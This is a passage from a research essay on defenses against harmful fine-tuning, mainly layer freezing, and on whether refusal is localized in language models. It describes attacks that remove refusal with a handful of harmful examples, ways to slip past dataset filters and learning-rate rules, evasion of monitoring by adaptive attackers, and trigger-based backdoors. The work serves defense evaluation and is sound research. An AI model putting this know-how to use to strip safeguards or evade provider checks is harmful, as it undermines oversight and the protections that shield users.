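Testing a fine-tuned model on harmless requests shows whether a defense preserves refusal by making the model refuse almost everything, but not whether the defense stops the model from learning what the customer wanted.

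The matched control tests the claim about location more than the protection. The freeze on Yi-1.5-9B fails this check at ten harmful examples, even though it would have protected a provider. The freeze on Llama passes easily at five examples but does not protect against someone who uploads twenty-five. Researchers also have to decide what to match, because two freezes can cover the same number of layers and still differ greatly in how well the remaining layers can learn the training data.

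A provider whose defense works only sometimes would benefit from detecting its failures. The detector that Lee and colleagues built missed most failed repairs. They set its alarm threshold using variants of a single instruction dataset, so its false alarm rate for other customers is unknown. A simpler option is to test every fine-tuned model with harmful requests before handing it over. This should catch ordinary loss of refusal, but it would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger. Either kind of monitoring becomes part of the defense, so an adaptive attacker should know about it and try to evade both the monitoring and the original defense.

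None of the five checks requires a search over settings or evidence that the attacked model is still capable, so they are best treated as necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues are even more cautious about their own, much longer checklist, warning that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest known defenses fail some items.

### Attacks outside the rules and claims beyond the evidence

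An attack should stay within the limits the defense's designers stated. If they claim that the defense resists changes to an image up to a certain size, a larger or different kind of change may teach researchers something useful but doesn't break the defense, according to Carlini and colleagues. Similarly, someone who downloads a model and unfreezes its layers refutes the claim that the freeze protects released weights, but not the claim that it protects a model whose provider enforces it.

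Qi and colleagues mostly followed this rule when they re-evaluated RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers had not claimed that it resists pruning or high learning rates, so the re-evaluation concentrated on fine-tuning at the rates those developers had tested. LoRA was a fair attack on TAR because TAR's developers had tested against it themselves.

Defenders who have tested only one fixed attack can claim resistance only to that attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that any given attack can be stopped by a defense that is otherwise worthless. For example, a provider that rejected every job with a learning rate of exactly 0.0002 would always block Lee and colleagues' standard attack, but an attacker could get past it by choosing 0.00021. Tramèr and colleagues therefore regard tests against existing attacks as a sanity check and want the evaluation to focus on new attacks aimed at the defense's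 weakest points.

A limited claim can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare durable safeguards to safes with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer can use this tested minimum to decide, for example, how often a guard needs to come past.

The comparison to a safe fits a fine-tuning service better than released weights. A service can limit the attacker's tools and time and can stop a suspicious job, but someone who has downloaded a model can work on it indefinitely without interruption. One person who removes a model's refusals can also give copies of the result to everyone else, while a burglar has to open each safe separately.

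### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

A breakable defense might still be worth having if it makes attacks take more time or money, and Qi and colleagues accept that some defenses may do this. Athalye and colleagues dismiss the argument, saying that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Their objection is strongest when the added time or money is still trivial. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, would cost only about $20 even after a hundredfold increase.

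A claim about cost should count failed runs too. If each run costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who repeats it until it works pays on average

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

A defense that makes each run ten times as expensive and halves its chance of success makes a successful attack twenty times as expensive on average. The attacker may also have to spend time finding a method that works, but only once, and other attackers can skip that work if someone publishes the method or the modified weights. When a model's weights are released, making attacks more expensive protects mainly against people who would give up quickly or who might remove the safeguard by accident.

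In a fine-tuning service, an attack that needs more harmful examples can be easier to detect. Suppose a filter has an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful example, and the provider rejects any dataset in which it catches one. A dataset with five harmful examples would get through 59% of the time, and one with twenty-five only 7%. Five examples are enough to remove refusal from an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B, but even ten are too few when layers 0 to 17 are frozen. Freezing these layers could therefore be useful alongside even a weak filter, though an attacker who wrote examples to evade the filter would reduce the benefit. No experiment has tested this combination.

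Many of the defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested delayed the attack little or not at all. A developer who claims that a defense makes an attack require more training should therefore report how much training each model needs to reach the same level of harmfulness with the same remaining capability.

### Turning "durable" into a testable claim

Athalye and colleagues illustrate a complete claim with a sentence that gives an accuracy, a limit on the changes to the image and what the attacker knows. "This layer freeze is durable" contains none of this information. For the freeze on Llama-3.1-8B, a testable version might be:

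> A provider fine-tunes the model with layers 0 to 17 frozen. A customer who knows this uploads up to 100 examples, at most ten of them harmful. The batch size is four, and the customer may choose any learning rate up to 0.001, any LoRA rank up to 64 and any number of epochs up to 20. No such customer can reduce the refusal rate on AdvBench below 70% while keeping 90% of the original model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

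The refusal threshold is 70% because a claim of 80% would already be false, since refusal fell to 74% in one of Lee and colleagues' runs with five harmful examples among 100. With fifteen, refusal was between 8% and 14%. The proposed limit of ten is between these two amounts, so the claim could easily fail.

The table lists the required test runs. The searches cover four kinds of dataset, with five or ten harmful examples either alone or mixed with ordinary examples to make 100 in total.

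| Runs | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0 | Measures initial refusal, needless refusals and accuracy |
| Search with layers 0–17 frozen, 40 trials per dataset | 160 | Finds the customer's most damaging settings |
| Same search with nothing frozen | 160 | Checks that the attack works without the defense |
| Same search with layers 14–31 frozen | 160 | Checks whether the position of the frozen layers matters |
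| Best settings from each search, ten new seeds | 120 | Checks that the results were not due to luck |
| Ordinary data only, with and without the freeze, ten seeds each | 20 | Measures the cost to honest customers |
| Attacks designed for this freeze | Open-ended | Looks for weaknesses that the searches cannot find |

Apart from the last row, this comes to 620 runs. Most are very short, so together they would take at most about 175,000 gradient steps. The 84 runs by Zloczower and colleagues took 283,500, with batches twice as large. Testing 620 models would take additional compute, but a research group that can already run this kind of study could run the experiment.

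Attacks designed to defeat the freeze would take the most thought. The claim limits harmful examples to ten but lets the customer choose the other ninety freely. *Safety Offset Learning* describes harmless training data that reduce refusal, so an obvious attack would combine such data with the ten harmful examples. If this works, it counts as a fair break because the customer has followed every rule in the claim.

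Even this plan has limited statistical power. If an attack succeeds in one run out of ten, it will fail on all ten new seeds about 35% of the time. With 100 test requests, a measured refusal rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so results near the threshold would need more requests. To claim protection against deliberate attackers, the provider would also have to test the freeze together with the filter meant to limit harmful examples to ten.

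The existing runs can't count toward the test, because they helped set the threshold. Athalye and colleagues similarly compare a final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers hold back until a model is finished. If the provider moves the frozen boundary after seeing the results, the attackers need another chance to attack the new version.

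## What a failed anchor shows about where safety is located

If a provider freezes the part of a model where researchers have located refusal, fine-tuning can still remove refusal by changing the layers that feed that part or the layers that use its output. The loss of refusal therefore does not show that refusal was never located there.

With layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B frozen, the attack changed only the 14 layers above them, yet the model went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to refusing almost none. The frozen layers might be the only ones that recognize harmful requests and still not determine the response.

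### Six explanations for a failure

A wrong location is only one of the possible explanations, and each has its own test.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The constraint was not really enforced | Compare the anchored part's weights and outputs before and after training |
| The attack wrecked the model | Check its fluency and its accuracy on ordinary tasks |
| The measure misled | Score the content of the responses as well as refusals |
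| The location was wrong | Apply an equally strict anchor elsewhere, at a dose where anchors can work, and see whether it protects as well |
| The location was right but incomplete | In the original model, remove what the unanchored parts contribute to refusal and see whether refusal falls |
| Trainable parts overrode or bypassed the anchored part | Connect the anchored part's output to the original upper layers, then to the retrained ones, and see which refuse |

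Enforcement is hard to check because a layer with frozen weights still produces a different output if training changes its input. The bands that Li and colleagues published for SPPFT start at layer 6 or higher, so an attacker can retrain the layers below and change what the frozen band receives. The scattered weights that Wei and colleagues froze have the same weakness. Freezing every layer from the first up to a chosen layer avoids it, since the frozen layers then produce the same outputs as before on any given text. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by copying hidden states at layer 12 from the attacked, partly frozen model into the original, which left refusal unchanged at 93% to 95%. For a penalty-based anchor, the equivalent check is to measure how much the anchored quantity has changed by the end of training, including on prompts that the penalty didn't cover.

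A broken model can make either side look successful. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that finds the parts of a model on which a safety behavior or a backdoor depends. In one test they left out the step that forces the method to choose clearly between keeping and removing each part. Removing the parts it then selected stopped a backdoor completely, but only because the model no longer worked: its accuracy on school mathematics also fell from about 72% to zero. The Llama freeze doesn't have this problem. Lee and colleagues counted refusals by phrase alone, then added a limit on perplexity, then a limit on repetition, and the three counts agreed to within three percentage points for every model.

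The choice of measure affects the result more for some models than for others. On Llama, the freeze failed whether judged by refusals or by the content of the responses, but on OLMo-2-13B, part of the apparent failure comes from counting only refusals.

For Llama, this leaves three explanations: the location was wrong, it was incomplete, or the trainable layers overrode it.

### The same freeze at five and a hundred examples

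A matched control can help show whether the anchor was in the wrong place, but only if the attack is neither too weak nor too strong. The control here freezes layers 14 to 31, at the top of the model, which is the same number of layers as the anchor. These are the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B at two attack doses.

| Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Layers 14–31 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
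| 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the position of the frozen layers matters for refusal, and H₀ that any 18 layers would protect it equally well. A result E changes the odds between them according to

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_0\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_0)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}$$

At five examples, refusal rates under the two freezes differ by at least 67 percentage points in all three runs. Such a gap would be very unlikely under H₀, so the first ratio on the right is large and the result strongly favors H₁. At a hundred examples, refusal is near zero under both freezes. A strong enough attack would produce this whether or not position matters, so the ratio is close to one and the odds barely change.

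The failure at a hundred examples does refute a different claim, that freezing layers 0 to 17 is enough to preserve refusal against an attack of that size. Anyone who believed that refusal is located in those layers, and that protecting them would therefore preserve it, would have to give up at least the second belief.

At a hundred examples, refusal has gone, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two freezes, but harmfulness scores show that the position of the frozen layers still matters. With LoRA, Llama-Guard rated 89% to 92% of responses unsafe under the located freeze and 96% to 97% under the matched one. With full fine-tuning, the gap was wider, at 67% to 85% against 96% to 98%. Weaker learning can't explain the wider gap, because the model with the located layers frozen fitted the harmful examples much better than the matched one did and still produced fewer unsafe responses.

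However, the position of the trained layers could matter for reasons that have little to do with safety. Every layer builds on the ones below it, so a few training steps in the lower layers may change any behavior faster than the same steps higher up. The runs that mixed five harmful examples with 95 ordinary ones give this idea some support, since the model learned the ordinary task better when its lower layers were trainable than when its upper layers were. But freezing the lower layers reduced the improvement on that task by only 10% to 20% while preventing most of the loss of refusal, which suggests that the effect is at least partly specific to refusal. This comparison is uneven because the model saw 19 times as many ordinary examples as harmful ones. A fairer control would use five examples to teach a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb, once with the lower layers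 frozen and once with the upper layers frozen. If freezing the lower layers blocked that habit too, the gap at five examples would be little evidence of anything specific to refusal.

The result also doesn't locate safety precisely. Eighteen layers are more than half the model, and the low-dose test didn't include smaller regions within them.

### Incomplete or overridden?

Relocation helps distinguish between the two remaining explanations. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, training changed the upper layers so that they stopped refusal even when they received an intact hidden state. The unrestricted attack had not done this. The difference suggests that the attack normally works through the located layers and uses the upper layers instead when the located ones are frozen, as one would expect if the trainable layers override the frozen ones. If the located layers had played no part in the ordinary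 attack, freezing them should have made little difference to how it worked.

The location may still have been incomplete, because the original model's upper layers may have contributed to refusal before any attack. Lee and colleagues tested this on four original models by deleting the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues from the hidden states. Deleting it at every layer reduced refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while deleting a random direction had no effect. They also found that the last layer that adds to this direction was above the transition depth in two of the models and below it in the other two.

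For the first two models, then, an anchor that stops at the transition depth leaves out layers that help produce refusal. For the other two, the lower layers had finished writing the direction, so an override is the more plausible explanation. However, this test covers only one direction, and adding that direction back to an attacked Llama model restored less than half of its refusals.

Deleting the direction from the final layer alone also eliminated refusal. The refusal signal has to pass through every layer after the one where it forms, and training could change any of those layers to remove it. This may be why training only the top layer was enough to stop Llama from refusing.

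In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the attack's effect seems to have built up just above the boundary, whereas in Llama most of it appeared about ten layers higher. Lee and colleagues copied hidden states from a partly frozen, attacked Tulu-3-8B into the original. Refusal was still 88% to 90% when they copied them at the first trainable layer, but it fell to 28–47% at the second and 12–25% at the third. OLMo-2-7B showed a similar gradual decline.

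### When an anchor holds

A successful anchor does not prove where safety is located, either. On Yi-1.5-9B, the located and matched freezes both preserved most refusals at ten harmful examples, so the located freeze's success is almost no evidence of where Yi's refusal is located.

The four possible outcomes of a matched comparison support different conclusions.

| | Matched anchor holds | Matched anchor fails |
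|---|---|---|
| **Located anchor holds** | No evidence about location; many such constraints may work (Yi at ten examples) | Position matters (Llama at five) |
| **Located anchor fails** | Evidence against the location | Little evidence; the attack may overwhelm both (Llama at a hundred) |

Telling the two outcomes in the top row apart requires a matched control. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be more helpful without updating the small set of parts they had linked to refusal. The share of harmless responses to AdvBench requests fell only from 95% to about 94%, compared with 89% after ordinary LoRA. They did not compare this with freezing a random set of the same size. The training data were also harmless, and ordinary LoRA did little damage for freezing the anchor to prevent.

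Even a matched control can mislead if researchers tune the method for one location and not the other. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness. In Alpaca-7B, an older model with 1,024 attention heads, they picked the 16 heads whose outputs best let a probe tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference was highly significant and looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

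They then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit that training could find for each set of heads. The chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't limited to particular heads, but so did many of the random sets. Of 24 heads picked at random, five worked equally well on their own, and none of the five had scored highly on the probe. The earlier gap had come from the editing method, which calculated its vectors from the same data used to select the heads.

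Anchors could produce the same illusion if researchers tune a penalty's strength at the location they favor and then use that strength at other locations, which gives the favored location an unfair advantage. Freezing layers avoids this problem because there is no strength to tune. But the attack may still need different settings for each freeze, since the layers left unfrozen may learn best at different rates.

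### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Before anyone tested these anchors, research on factual knowledge had distinguished locating a fact in a model from controlling it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the language model GPT-J assigned a probability of 0.92 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original internal values at one place at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that information about the fact passes through that place.

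Other researchers had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit there. If tracing were a good guide, the two would rise together. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

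The main editing method had an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing result to explain. But the finding also held for other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, so an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. They conclude only that causal tracing answers a different question from the one someone editing the model needs answered, not that it is wrong.

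Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that some kinds of localization do help. They distinguish methods that only track effects on the output from methods that analyze the steps in between. They used the second kind to find the layers that retrieve a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, rather than the later layers that turn it into an answer. They changed facts about 16 or 64 athletes by training only the retrieval layers of three models. Then they retrained each model on the true facts for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten knowledge came back, compared with up to 63% when they used causal tracing to choose the parts to edit. Editing randomly chosen parts of equal size also did worse.

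This is good evidence that the right localization can make a change last longer, though the retraining test was informative for only one of the editing tasks. In the others, relearning was either too easy or too hard under every method. The result also doesn't transfer directly to safety anchors, because an editor needs to break only one step in retrieval to make a model forget a fact, while a defender has to protect every step that refusal depends on, through to the output.

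### Computed, changeable and defensible places

"Where refusal is located" can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean where the original model detects a harmful request and computes the decision to refuse, or where training can change refusal. It can also mean which parts of the model must be held fixed so that no attack through the rest succeeds, which is what a defender needs to know.

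The last two are closely related. Call a set of layers changeable if an attacker, within a stated threat model, can remove refusal by training only those layers. Then for any set of layers P,

$$P\text{ is defensible}\iff\text{the layers outside }P\text{ are not changeable}$$

This condition does not depend on whether the model computes refusal in P. If the model does, that may be a good reason to try P, but the defender still has to test everything outside P.

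For Llama-3.1-8B, the condition rules out many candidates. Training only the last layer on a hundred harmful examples removed nearly all refusals. Training only the first layer did too, leaving refusal at 1% to 3%, with 88% to 95% of responses rated unsafe. A defensible set at that dose must therefore include both layers. The first layer has barely begun to process the text, so it seems unlikely to compute refusal. Training a layer can thus remove refusal even if the model computes it elsewhere. Lee and colleagues always left at least one end of the model trainable, so it is unknown whether freezing both ends and leaving some middle layers trainable would preserve refusal.

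Defensibility also depends on the attacker, so it can change while the place where the original model computes refusal stays the same. Under the settings tested, layers 0 to 17 were defensible against five or ten harmful examples but not against twenty-five, although the original model was the same in each case.

### Do many ways around an anchor count against localization?

A failed anchor arguably counts against localization, because if safety is in one part of a model, other parts should matter less. Yet an attacker can remove Llama's refusals through its first layer, its last layer, or any of the random rank-one updates that Lu and colleagues tried. Wang and Veitch argue that a behavior isn't localized in any useful sense if its proposed location works no better than a random one. By that standard, refusal looks more like a product of the whole computation, and its supposed location may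 only be where one experiment happened to find a large effect.

Even within one study, the location of safety can depend on how it is defined. Yu and colleagues found that removing 3.03% of Llama's attention heads and 0.79% of its neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. They also looked for a small set of parts that would block harmful requests with the rest of the model switched off, and found one with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons. The parts necessary for refusal are evidently not the same as the parts sufficient to produce it. The second set is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its success rate of zero on harmful requests would also occur if it refused everything or could no longer write a useful sentence.

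The safety mechanism could be real but vulnerable, because there are usually more ways to break something than places where it works. If refusal depends on a series of steps, an attacker can interrupt any of them, so we would expect many attacks to succeed even if a small part of the model made the decision. Stronger evidence against localization would be refusal that survives the removal of the located part. In the models that Wei and colleagues and Yu and colleagues studied, removing that part eliminated refusal but preserved most of the models' general ability. For example, Llama's MMLU score fell only from 69.7% to 64.2% in Yu and colleagues' study.

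There is also evidence that one step can fail while another keeps working. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) fitted two probes to models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, one to predict whether a request was harmful and one to predict whether the model would refuse it. After fine-tuning, the harm probe still scored 0.98, but the refusal probe failed. In the larger model, hidden states in layers 15 to 19 changed 25% to 50% more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. These layers could be where the decision broke down, or they could be passing on a change from lower layers, and a probe isn't enough to determine which.

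On balance, the number of successful attacks is poor evidence about where the original model computes refusal. The removal experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that some small parts of the model matter a great deal. But those who doubt localization are right that anchoring a real mechanism is of little use to a defender if an attacker can leave that mechanism intact and still get a harmful answer.

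### How far the evidence reaches

The freezing experiments that tested relocation cover six models from four families. Lee and colleagues point out that even a pattern found in all four families, such as the transition moving deeper as the dose increases, can't reach a one-sided p-value below 0.0625, because if each family were equally likely to go either way, all four would match the prediction by chance one time in sixteen. They also estimated transition depths only from the 72 of 99 runs in which the attack worked. In most of those runs they patched just eight layers per model, so the depths from them are accurate only to within three to five layers.

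The study also used one training objective and one harmful dataset, and it varied the frozen boundary step by step only on Llama.

Wei and colleagues ran their removal experiments only on Llama-2 chat models. The clearest demonstrations that locating something in a model does not always show where to control it concern facts and truthfulness. Refusal may behave differently from a fact such as which city the Space Needle is in, because refusal has to work for requests on almost any subject.
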